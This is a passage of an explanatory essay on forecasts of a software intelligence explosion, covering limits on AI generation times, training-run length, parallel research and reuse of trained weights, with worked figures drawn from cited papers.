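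The difference matters for forecasts that add up ever shorter doubling times, such as Chan and colleagues' 17-month estimate. If a single training run produces eight doublings at once, researchers can't use the first seven to find the eighth.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) described a feedback loop in computer hardware that gets faster with each cycle. He assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time would fall to two years, and it would keep falling as developers bought more machines.

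The time this takes to reach infinity depends on spending. If a year's budget at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, the equations give an infinite result after about 11 years. With ten times the budget, it takes less than five. Solomonoff regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought it very likely that the community could grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

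Ord gives a simpler version of the model in which AI does all the research. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. With each later doubling again taking half as long, infinitely many fit into four years. Because this version explicitly shortens the generation times, it reaches a singularity even when progress comes in discrete steps.

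*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers that produce the knowledge used to make computers faster. Growth is exponential if their total power is proportional to knowledge, and reaches infinity in finite time if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. Ord points out the same kind of boundary when counting generations of machines. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, it needs 1/n of the time to design its successor, which just fails the Zeno condition that the total time be finite. If it is n² times as fast, the total is finite.

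### A floor under the generation time

Take a loop in which the first generation lasts 100 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The generations last 100, 80, 64, 51 and 41 days and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into

100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500 days

If no generation can be shorter than ten days, the limit takes effect after 11 generations, on day 457. Each later generation takes ten days, so only four are completed in the next 43 days, instead of the infinitely many there would be without the limit. Progress then continues at about 36 generations a year.

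How much this matters depends on how far software can improve. Suppose that each generation doubles the level of software, not counting any gains used to shorten the loop, and that software can double at most 40 times.

| Shortest possible generation | Generations before the floor applies | Day on which the floor applies | Day of the 40th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | – | – | 500 |
| 1 day | 21 | 495 | 514 |
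| 10 days | 11 | 457 | 747 |
| 30 days | 6 | 369 | 1,389 |
| 100 days (no shortening) | – | – | 4,000 |

A ten-day floor on generation time removes the singularity but delays the last doubling by only eight months. A 30-day floor delays it by about two and a half years. These figures somewhat overstate the delays, because a developer that can't shorten generations any further can put all its efficiency gains into capability. If each 20% cut in generation time had been using up a third of a doubling, the 40th doubling would come on about day 677 with the ten-day floor.

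If generation time has a floor, it also matters less whether the original series of generation times had a finite total. Generations of 100/n days fail the Zeno condition because their total is infinite, but they reach ten days after 293 days, much sooner than the generations that shrink by 20% each time.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could contribute to an explosion take anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI system rewriting its own scaffolding could complete a loop in seconds, although improvements to scaffolding alone would probably run out quickly. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades. For a new pretraining run, the minimum generation time depends partly on how long each training step takes.

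### Davidson's two analyses

Both of Davidson's analyses for Forethought end in a singularity, but in different ways. In the theoretical analysis, the pace of the whole loop doubles after a fixed number of software doublings. If each generation brings the same number of doublings, generation times shrink by a constant percentage and satisfy the Zeno condition. For example, if the first generation takes 15 months, each generation brings five doublings, and the pace doubles after ten, then each generation takes 71% as long as the last, and all of them together take 51 months.

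A singularity requires the time taken by every part of the loop to keep shrinking. If developers always spent two days testing a new model before using it, there could be no singularity, even if research and training became instantaneous. Davidson's conclusion that retraining won't stop progress from accelerating still holds, because progress can accelerate without a singularity.

The spreadsheet model with continuous retraining has no generation time, because the partly trained model does the research and no improvement has to wait for a training run to finish. Progress therefore compounds continuously, as in an ordinary differential equation, and can reach infinity.

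If the developer updated its AI researchers only once every 30 days, the researchers would improve a finite number of times by any date, and the singularity in the spreadsheet would disappear. In the reconstruction for N = 3, updating every 30 days makes little difference at first. AI productivity rises a thousandfold by about day 393, compared with day 347 under continuous updating. On day 454, when productivity becomes infinite under continuous updating, researchers updated every 30 days are about 12,000 times as productive as they were at the start.

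### The phases of an explosion

If generation time has a floor and each generation improves AI by a constant proportion, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Before it starts, human research produces exponential progress. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine timescales and the growth rate climbs, so progress is super-exponential. Once generation times stop falling, progress is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches a ceiling.

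In the example with a ten-day floor, the super-exponential phase lasts 457 days, during which the doubling time falls from 100 days to about ten. Fast exponential growth then lasts up to 290 days before software can improve no further.

The exponential phase depends on each generation improving AI by the same factor. If returns to research stayed above 1, each generation would improve AI by a larger factor than the last, as in the example with 100-day generations, and growth would remain super-exponential even with generation time at its floor. If returns fell, each generation would improve AI by a smaller factor than the last, and there could be no clear exponential phase. Ord allows for other patterns of gains.

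The ceiling could also be well below the best intelligence that physics allows. For example, AI systems might lack training data for some important skills, or the system that starts the explosion might have limitations that its successors never overcome.

### What becomes infinite

Whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure capability. If capability doubles every year on one scale, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount every year, and both may be reasonable ways to describe the same systems. Whether there is a singularity depends less on the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

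But some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. That average becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes on a kind of task, even though its success rate has only reached 100%. Even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI better than people at everything, because current training methods work best when there is a clear way to score the result.

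The growth equation treats A as efficiency, so its singularity is an explosion in the amount of AI labour available rather than in intelligence. Ord thinks this may give a lower bound on what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### A constant speed-up and the case for reporting

Progress could be dangerous without reaching a singularity or even accelerating continuously. If AI made research ten times faster and the shape of the curve stayed the same, the world would make a decade of progress every year. Ord worries that AI capabilities could then outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would also leave fewer chances to learn from the harms of less capable ones, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals could gain a much bigger lead.

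Three-month training runs wouldn't rule out ten years of algorithmic progress in one year. With four generations a year, each would need to bring two and a half years' worth of progress. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year, so each generation would need to be about a 16-fold improvement.

Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Release dates are a poor substitute, because a company that overlaps its training runs can release models more often without shortening any run.

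Reports would show whether generation times were falling and whether they had begun to level off, but they couldn't establish in advance that growth would be singular. Generations of 100, 50, 33 and 25 days shrink faster at first than generations of 100, 80, 64 and 51 days. Yet if the first series continues as 100/n, its total grows without limit, while the second adds up to 500 days if each generation remains 20% shorter than the last.

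The same problem affects growth rates. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would be finite at every date, even though the first few months might look like the start of a singularity. Estimates of r also have this problem, because they come from progress over a limited range. Ord counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but thinks researchers should also look at how those returns are changing and how far generation times can fall.

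## Lower limits on the length of a training run

How far generation times can fall depends partly on how short a training run can get. A run consists of many small steps called updates, each of which adjusts the weights after one batch of text. Every update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so updates have to happen one after another, and

length of run = number of updates × time per update

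Training a model on 100 trillion tokens in batches of 100 million requires a million updates, which take 58 days at five seconds each or 12 days at one second each. More chips can speed up each update, but an update can't start until the previous one has finished.

### Some gains shorten a run more than others

In Davidson's analysis, any doubling of training efficiency can halve the length of a run. This is right as long as the chips spend nearly all their time on arithmetic. But chips that share the work of an update also have to exchange results, and reducing the amount of arithmetic doesn't speed up that exchange.

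To see how the limit works, suppose each five-second update consists of 4.5 seconds of arithmetic and half a second of waiting for data. The half-second is only illustrative.

| Change | Updates | Seconds per update | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 58 |
| Arithmetic 10 times cheaper | 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 11 |
| Arithmetic 100 times cheaper | 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 6.3 |
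| Same result from a tenth of the tokens | 295,000 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Arithmetic 10 times cheaper and a tenth of the tokens | 295,000 | 0.65 | 2.2 |

Making arithmetic ten times cheaper cuts the run to about a fifth of its length. Another tenfold gain doesn't even halve it again, and however cheap the arithmetic becomes, a million updates with half a second of waiting take 5.8 days. Learning from fewer tokens helps more because it also reduces the number of updates. (It removes about 70% of them here, rather than 90%, because smaller datasets call for smaller batches.)

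AI systems have already produced both kinds of gain on a small scale. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix-multiplication routine reduced the time needed for arithmetic, and Fable 5's work on the NanoGPT speedrun reduced the number of updates by 17%.

### How large a batch can be

A developer can also reduce the number of updates by using larger batches. Each batch of text gives an estimate of which way to adjust the weights, and a larger batch gives a more precise estimate, which allows a bigger adjustment. Once the estimate is precise, extra text adds little. The critical batch size is the largest batch size at which the model still learns about as much per token as it does with smaller batches.

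McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018:

improvement per update = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + b*/b)

Here b is the batch size and b* is the critical batch size. When b equals b*, each update makes half as much progress as it would with an infinitely large batch. Raising the batch size from b* to ten times b* would cut the number of updates by 45%, but the run would use 5.5 times as many tokens. With a fixed stock of chips, processing the extra tokens would usually make the run longer.

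The formula gives the general shape of the trade-off, but its inventors' method for estimating b* is unreliable. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took partly trained versions of two open models, with one billion and seven billion weights, and trained copies of each for another two billion tokens at different batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. It was near zero early in training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens in both models. The older method gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

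Large batches do harm only early in training, so Merrill and colleagues started with a small batch and doubled it twice during training. The smaller model reached a slightly better loss than in its original run, with 43% fewer updates. A developer that isn't already doing this could shorten its runs considerably, but it could make this gain only once.

Other measurements suggest that the critical batch size keeps growing with the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to experiments in 2024:

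critical batch size = 22.91 × (number of training tokens)^0.47

For 100 trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of 87 million tokens, close to the batch size in the example. If a better method needed only a tenth of the tokens, the critical batch size would fall to 30 million and the number of updates would fall by a factor of 3.4. But the formula may not hold at these scales, since the paper used it only for runs of up to 152 billion tokens. If the critical batch size levelled off at 17 million instead, training on 100 trillion tokens would take six million updates. At half a second per update, the run would last at least 35 days.

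Better training methods may also raise the critical batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports tests on 10.4 billion tokens, for which the 2024 formula gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens. Batches of two million tokens made almost no difference to the final loss, so the limit for that training method was higher. The estimates may differ partly because each group of researchers tolerated a different amount of extra loss.

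The critical batch size may not be the best one to use. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes it from the batch size that produces the best final model, and notes that the cost of experiments has severely limited research on the latter.

### Moving data between chips

The half-second of waiting in the example represents a real constraint. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) analyses this constraint with a theoretical model. Developers can give each chip a different part of the batch, a different part of each layer, different layers, or different "experts" (sections of a network that process only some of the tokens). All four methods give each chip a smaller piece of work and require chips to exchange results.

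If a developer divides the work of training too finely, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An NVIDIA H100 chip can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. To avoid sitting idle, it has to use each number it fetches many times, which requires multiplying blocks of numbers at least about 900 wide. Links between chips are even slower than main memory.

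Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month training run on H100s would start to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10^28 operations and would be impossible above about 2 × 10^31. The higher limit comes from latency, the unavoidable delay in starting a calculation and passing on its result, which they put at nine microseconds per matrix multiplication. A network with 100 layers needs at least 400 matrix multiplications in sequence for every update, so each update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, even with unlimited chips.

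For a run of a million updates, this floor is only one hour. Current training is far above it. For Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, a single matrix multiplication during training would have taken a chip about a millisecond at full speed, more than 100 times the latency.

But chips become less efficient well before a run reaches the latency floor. The paper calculates how large a run can be in three months, and its formula can also show how short a run can be on a fixed stock of chips. The size of the largest run that keeps the chips busy grows with the square of the run's length. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a tenth, the run takes a tenth of the time, but the largest efficient run of that length is 100 times smaller than before, so there are too many chips for the smaller job.

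On these figures, a 90-day run of 10^27 operations could be shortened about 20-fold, to four or five days, before waiting for data became a serious problem. A 90-day run of 10^28 operations could be shortened only by half. Davidson's simulated 100-day run of 10^29 operations would already be past the efficient limit, at least on H100s. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their closed-form estimates could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, because small errors in the inputs have a large effect.

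The most important input is the batch size, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set at four million tokens. The size of the largest efficient run grows with the square of the batch size, so the 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues later measured would raise the limit about 18-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's own limit rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 operations under a more optimistic rule for how batch size grows as training runs get larger.

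They were also unsure whether second-order methods, which account for how the slope of the loss changes, would ever be practical for frontier models. These methods might allow much larger batches. Muon, the speedrun algorithm now used for some large models, borrows ideas from this family, so second-order methods now seem more likely to become practical.

Developers have not used up the room to shorten training runs as quickly as the paper predicted. It expected training runs to reach 10^28 operations around 2027, but most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26. By the same formula, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations could be shortened 200-fold, to about 11 hours.

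AI researchers could loosen some of these limits through software. About half of the nine-microsecond delay comes from overheads in standard matrix-multiplication programs. Wider networks with fewer layers would also need fewer operations in sequence, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce performance. Faster links between chips would help more, but hardware stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion.

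### Work before and after the run

A new model also needs preparation and testing, and developers publish little about how long these take. If they add two weeks to a 90-day run, the whole process takes 104 days. Cutting the run to nine days without shortening the other steps reduces the total to 23 days, so training becomes ten times shorter but the whole process only about 4.5 times shorter. Any step that never gets shorter rules out a singularity.

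Before a large run, developers try out designs and settings on smaller models. These trials are training runs too, so they speed up as training does, and AI researchers could design and analyse many of them at once. Merrill and colleagues found similar critical batch sizes in their two models, which suggests that some settings carry over from small models to larger ones. But if each trial depends on the result of the last, extra researchers can't run them all at once. Developers may also not discover that a method works only on small models until they try it on a large one.

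Chips also fail during training, and engineers then have to reload a saved copy of the weights and repeat the lost work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave failures out of their model but think developers could probably manage them even with a million chips. If the number of chips is fixed, routine failures take up a roughly constant share of the run. For example, if a failure happens every eight hours and sets the run back half an hour, about 6% of the time is lost, whether the run lasts 90 days or nine.

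An unusual fault is a bigger problem for a short run, because finding the cause can take days. AI systems could speed up this work, but they are not yet reliable at it. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

After training, the developer has to check what the model can do and whether it is safe to use. AI systems can write tests, run thousands of them in parallel and grade the answers. They can do less to shorten tests that involve watching a model work on a long project, or to reduce the time that human reviewers need. A developer could save time by skipping some checks, but it would then be handing its research to a system it understood less well.

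Governments could also prevent these steps from shrinking. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring independent evaluation before a company uses a model internally, or limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. Either rule could set a minimum generation time.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats all these steps as a single delay. In this model, a number R compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. If R is above 1, gains compound from one generation to the next. If research is very fast, the rate at which an initial gain grows approaches

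ln R ÷ length of the development cycle

With an R of 2 and a three-month cycle, the gain can double at most once every three months, however much research the developer does. A day saved in testing shortens the cycle as much as a day saved in training. The length of the cycle does not affect whether R exceeds 1, which agrees with Davidson's conclusion that retraining slows an acceleration but does not prevent it.

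### A ceiling on parallel research

Burtsev notes that there may be only so much research that AI systems can usefully do at the same time, and that this limit could take effect before the one set by the length of the cycle. The growth equation has no such limit, an objection Ho and Whitfill also raise. With λ at 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress whether a developer starts with ten or ten million, so the equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in ten minutes.

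*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible. The article summarises a longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, for Epoch AI, where Trammell is head of economics. In one of its examples, engineers try to raise the productivity of a robot factory. They have to identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and no number of engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes.

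Trammell's model therefore includes another input, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever allows researchers to divide up work, do it simultaneously and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, research labour or this technology, limits the amount of effective research. Trammell thinks labour has usually been scarcer, but that this could change if automation suddenly provides millions of researchers.

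The effect on the condition for an explosion is easiest to see in a simplified version of the growth equation. Let the ceiling on useful research rise in proportion to A^φ, where A is the level of software. While the ceiling is below the available labour, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λφ−β) instead of A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates only if

r × φ > 1

With an r of 1.25 and λ at 1, the outcomes are as follows.

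| How fast the ceiling rises | Trammell's case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research labour (φ of 1 or more) | The standard result survives | The pace doubles after 5 software doublings |
| More slowly than labour, but faster than research gets harder (φ = 0.9) | An explosion still happens, but more slowly | The pace doubles after 10 software doublings |
| Only as fast as research gets harder (φ = 0.8) | Growth may be faster but doesn't keep accelerating | Exponential growth |

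If φ were below 0.8, progress would slow down. A modest shortfall in how well researchers can work in parallel can therefore double N or prevent an acceleration, even though r is above 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a more general condition with the same structure. It multiplies three elasticities (the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%): the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to more efficient algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. A ceiling on parallel research lowers the response of research effort, so a high return to research isn't enough by itself.

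Historical estimates of r can't rule out this problem. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their supplementary material that researchers have tested these growth models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

### Parallel research and parallel training

Trammell's ceiling limits how many researchers can do useful work at once, while the critical batch size limits how much of a single training run can happen at once. Better coordination between AI researchers would raise the research ceiling, but a million training updates would still have to happen one after another. A research ceiling changes the condition for acceleration, though the equation still reaches infinity by a finite date if the ceiling rises fast enough. A minimum length for training runs doesn't change that condition, but it means each generation takes at least that long.

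The two limits overlap because many experiments are training runs. Trammell says such experiments have "serial depth", since parts of the computation have to wait for earlier parts. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but each one still takes just as long.

A research ceiling could also make training faster, because if additional AI researchers add little, a developer can use their chips for training instead. In Davidson's spreadsheets, half the chips run AI researchers, so this could free a lot of capacity. Runs would get shorter until batch size or data movement prevented further gains.

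### How high the research ceiling might be

AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell thinks automation could therefore bring a large one-time increase in the ceiling. If AI systems learned to exchange internal states directly instead of writing messages, coordination might stop being much of a problem, and experiment time would be the main limit.

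Developers could also run fewer copies of a model at higher speed. A hundred researchers who think ten times as fast need less coordination than a thousand at normal speed, so this helps most when research is hard to divide up. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment. In the past, adding researchers may have brought diminishing returns partly because growing fields had to recruit less able people, which wouldn't apply to copies of the same model.

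Copies of an AI tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Better research taste would also speed up progress without adding researchers.

None of this establishes how fast the ceiling would rise, and Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably lead to an explosion. The objection is mainly to forecasts of its timing, which leave out a quantity that researchers have barely studied. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time, to see when extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. The speedrun's existing records could also help, because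 improvements that work independently could have been found at the same time, while those that depend on earlier ones probably had to come in order.

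## Continuing from existing weights instead of starting again

The limits on batch size and data movement apply to a complete training run, which a developer could avoid by starting the next model from existing weights instead of random ones. Forethought's continuous-retraining simulation assumes that the old training keeps its full value. Experiments on reusing weights give some idea of how realistic that assumption is.

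### New data for the same network

Continued pretraining trains an existing network on more text without changing its architecture. Towards the end of pretraining, developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. They have to raise it again before the model can learn much from new data, but the larger adjustments overwrite some of what it learned earlier. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues limited this loss by mixing a small share of the original data into the new data when they raised the learning rate. Models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from new text this way and got almost no worse on the old text.

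Mixing in old data takes little computation. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with 100 billion tokens in each of several languages. Replaying a little old data was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but replaying a lot was worse than enlarging it.

So forgetting is manageable. The larger cost is that a heavily trained model gains less from further training. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 training runs on models of up to a billion weights. They trained base models on web text for different lengths of time, then continued with code or mathematics. The final loss fitted the formula

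L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage, D₂ is the number in the second, and the other symbols are positive constants. A longer first stage gives the second stage a better starting point, but it also shrinks the exponent on D₂, so the loss falls more slowly from there. In one of the paper's examples, the exponent would reach zero for a base trained on 10^17 tokens. On that figure, a base trained on 100 trillion tokens would have an exponent 40% smaller than a base trained on one trillion. This is far outside the range of the experiments, and Liew and Kato expect the formula to break down well before the exponent reaches zero.

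The effect is a problem for a developer that never restarts, because D₁ includes everything it has trained on and grows with every generation. However, these experiments changed the data or the size of the network, but not the training algorithm. A better algorithm might offset some of the slowdown.

### Enlarging a trained network

A developer that wants a larger model can make each layer wider or add layers, often by copying existing ones. Older methods such as Net2Net set the new weights so that the enlarged network at first produces exactly the same output as the small one. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) found in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* that the outputs don't need to match. They multiplied the old weights by 0.4, filled the new positions with zeros and added random noise to all the weights. Language models enlarged this way did better than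 those enlarged with Net2Net, probably because the new parts were freer to learn something different from the old ones.

In their tests, on models of up to 1.2 billion weights, doubling the size of a network gave the most reliable gains. Beyond a certain growth factor, training from scratch worked just as well. The gains also shrank with longer training, and were clearest at or below 20 tokens per weight. That is discouraging for frontier models, because a network with a trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens would be at 100 tokens per weight. Similarly, when Liew and Kato doubled a model from half a billion to a billion weights, the enlarged model was ahead early on, but a billion-weight model trained from scratch eventually overtook it.

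How much computation enlarging a model saves depends on whether the training of the original model is counted. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) reports on enlarging fully trained models by copying layers and adding slightly altered copies of experts. For the same additional computation, the enlarged model's average accuracy was 10.6% better than that of a model trained from scratch. When the computation used to train the original model was included, the two approaches performed about equally well, with enlargement perhaps slightly ahead. The first comparison is the relevant one in a software intelligence explosion, because the developer has already trained the old model and is using it.

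Some developers start larger models from the weights of smaller ones. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes doing this for a family of Japanese language models. In preliminary experiments, it kept the training loss lower throughout. The report notes that such gains usually shrink or even reverse as training continues, so the approach relies on runs being too expensive to last that long. A frontier developer with far more computation can't assume that its runs will be short enough.

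### From a dense network to a mixture of experts

A dense network uses every weight to process every token. A mixture of experts sends each token to only a few of its experts, so it can have many more weights without more computation per token. To convert a dense network into a mixture of experts, developers copy part of each layer several times and use the copies as the experts. This changes the architecture, but the new model starts out about as good as the old one.

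However, the experts start out identical and are only useful once they differ. Liew, Kato and Takase found in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) that a longer-trained dense model gives a lower initial loss but makes it harder for the experts to specialise. One solution is to discard some of the old training. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) reset part of each expert to random values, with a ratio of one half in its largest test. The resulting model, with eight experts built from a dense model of 3.7 billion weights, stayed ahead throughout the run of a model trained from scratch. It also did better than a dense 3.7-billion-weight model trained on 2.1 trillion tokens.

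A developer can make this conversion only once. Many large models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, are already mixtures of experts, so their developers would have to add experts or layers instead.

### Distillation from an older model

Distillation trains a new network to imitate an old one without reusing its weights. The new network learns to match the probabilities that the old one gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token that came next in the text, so the new network can reach a given quality with less data. It can also have any architecture.

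Training a new network to imitate the old one saves less time than the other methods because the new network starts from random weights and still needs a long series of updates. The old network also has to process all the training text, which adds about a third to the computation per token if the two networks are the same size. Imitation mostly brings the new network up to the old one's level, so most of the improvement has to come from later training.

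### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The best-documented case of carrying weights through a long series of changes is OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 by having it play against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how, over ten months, the developers changed the network, the information it received and the actions it could take, while the game's publisher changed the rules. Restarting after each change would have taken too long, so the developers created techniques, which they called surgery, for continuing from the existing weights.

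The basic technique resembles Net2Net. When the developers added units to a layer, they gave the new units random incoming weights and set the outgoing weights to zero. The new units therefore had no effect on the next layer at first, but training could change that if they were useful. This didn't work for the network's memory, whose units feed back into themselves. When the developers doubled the memory in August 2018, taking the network from 44 million to 157 million weights, they used random values small enough not to hurt its play. They introduced new actions in a gradually rising share of the practice games.

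OpenAI successfully made more than twenty changes during OpenAI Five's training while continuing from the existing weights, and many other attempts failed. One of the last changes was the switch to a new version of Dota 2, eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019.

Afterwards OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final network and rules.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
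|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Calendar time | About 10 months | About 2 months |
| Time spent training | 180 days | At most 55 days |
| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 by the championship match | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

The paper's main text gives 12 June as the end of Rerun, but the appendix gives 12 July, which fits the stated two months. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. The figures include only the computation for adjusting weights, which was about 30% of the cost, and leave out the practice games.

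Rerun needed a fifth of the computation and a fifth of the calendar time that OpenAI Five did. OpenAI Five spent only a little over three times as long training, because it lost months of calendar time to restarts and abandoned changes. Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped it.

The developers still had reasons not to restart more often. Rerun depended on what they had learned in the previous ten months, and twenty successive runs of two months each would have taken 40 months, though Berner and colleagues admit that they would have made fewer changes if they had been restarting each time. With surgery, an improvement could reach the playing system within a week or two, and the developers could test features that matter only at a high level of play.

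But the old weights seemed to limit the system. OpenAI Five's skill levelled off below Rerun's. Surgery could add parts to the network but generally couldn't remove them, so obsolete inputs stayed in place, set to constant values. After months of training had failed to correct 128 leftover weights, a team member discovered by accident that setting them to zero produced a version that beat the unmodified one about 55% of the time. A parallel OpenAI project on a robot hand avoided the problem by training a new network to imitate the old one, much as in distillation.

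Comparing Rerun with OpenAI Five does not isolate the effect of starting from new weights, because Rerun also had the larger network from the first day and a simpler schedule of training settings. Starting with the final design also caused a problem that OpenAI Five had avoided. With one powerful item available from the beginning, Rerun could fall into a feedback loop that made it play worse. OpenAI Five had encountered the item only after months of training.

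The case supports both sides of the retraining debate. Developers carried the weights through many changes that would otherwise each have required a new run. A later run from scratch, with all the accumulated improvements, was much shorter and gave a better result. The network had about 159 million weights and generated its own data by playing a game, so the ratios may be quite different for language models.

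### What frontier developers do

Mallik and colleagues write that enlarging trained networks remains largely absent from production, despite a lot of research. Continued pretraining is much more common.

Google's documents describe reusing models within a generation but starting again between generations. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states the same about Gemma 4, and adds that later models in the Gemma 4 family build on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The smaller Flash models form a longer chain, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash is based on Gemini 3 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, 2026) and Gemini 3.6 Flash is based on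 Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, 2026).

"Based on" could mean anything from a long period of further pretraining to post-training alone. A statement that a model isn't a modification of an earlier one doesn't clearly rule out distillation. Other companies may work differently.

OpenAI's recent progress may be a larger version of Rerun. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. gw suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied everything it had learned in a few new runs. That would help explain why its pretraining loss began to fall so much faster in 2026. gw presents this outsider's guess as a default explanation that others should try to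 improve on.

### How much time continuing saves

Reusing weights saves the largest share of training time when the next model is only slightly better than the last. Suppose the old model took 90 days to train and researchers have since made training four times as efficient. Repeating the old run would now take 22.5 days, so reusing its weights can save at most 22.5 days, however good the new model has to be.

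Continuing from existing weights saves less if further training on them is less effective than the same amount of training in a fresh run. The last column of the table assumes it is two thirds as effective. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it for frontier models.

| Effective compute of the new model, relative to the old | From scratch (days) | Continuing, at full value (days) | Continuing, at two thirds of full value (days) |
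|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 27 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 2 times | 45 | 23 | 34 |
| 3 times | 68 | 45 | 68 |
| 10 times | 225 | 203 | 304 |

If further training of existing weights is only a fraction d as effective as training from scratch, continuing is faster only when the new model needs less than 1/(1 − d) times the effective compute of the old one. This matches the experiments, in which models with reused weights led early but models trained from scratch later overtook them.

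During a software intelligence explosion, a developer could therefore make several small updates to its AI researchers, each taking days, and train a new model from scratch once the old weights had become a handicap. If the developer's stock of chips were fixed, that training run would compete for compute with the updates and the research.

The assumption behind continuous retraining is most plausible for better data and for training algorithms that work on the existing network. It is weaker for larger networks, and it fails for an architecture that can't use the old weights, where the developer has to distil or start again. Most of the published tests involve small models and a single change of data or size, whereas the simulation assumes that training absorbs one improvement after another at full value. A developer can restart whenever continuing becomes slower, so the realistic delay probably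 lies between the two cases in the earlier reconstruction for N = 3, which reached infinity after 15 months with continuous retraining and 28 months with every model trained from scratch.

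## Improving a fixed base model through post-training and cheaper inference

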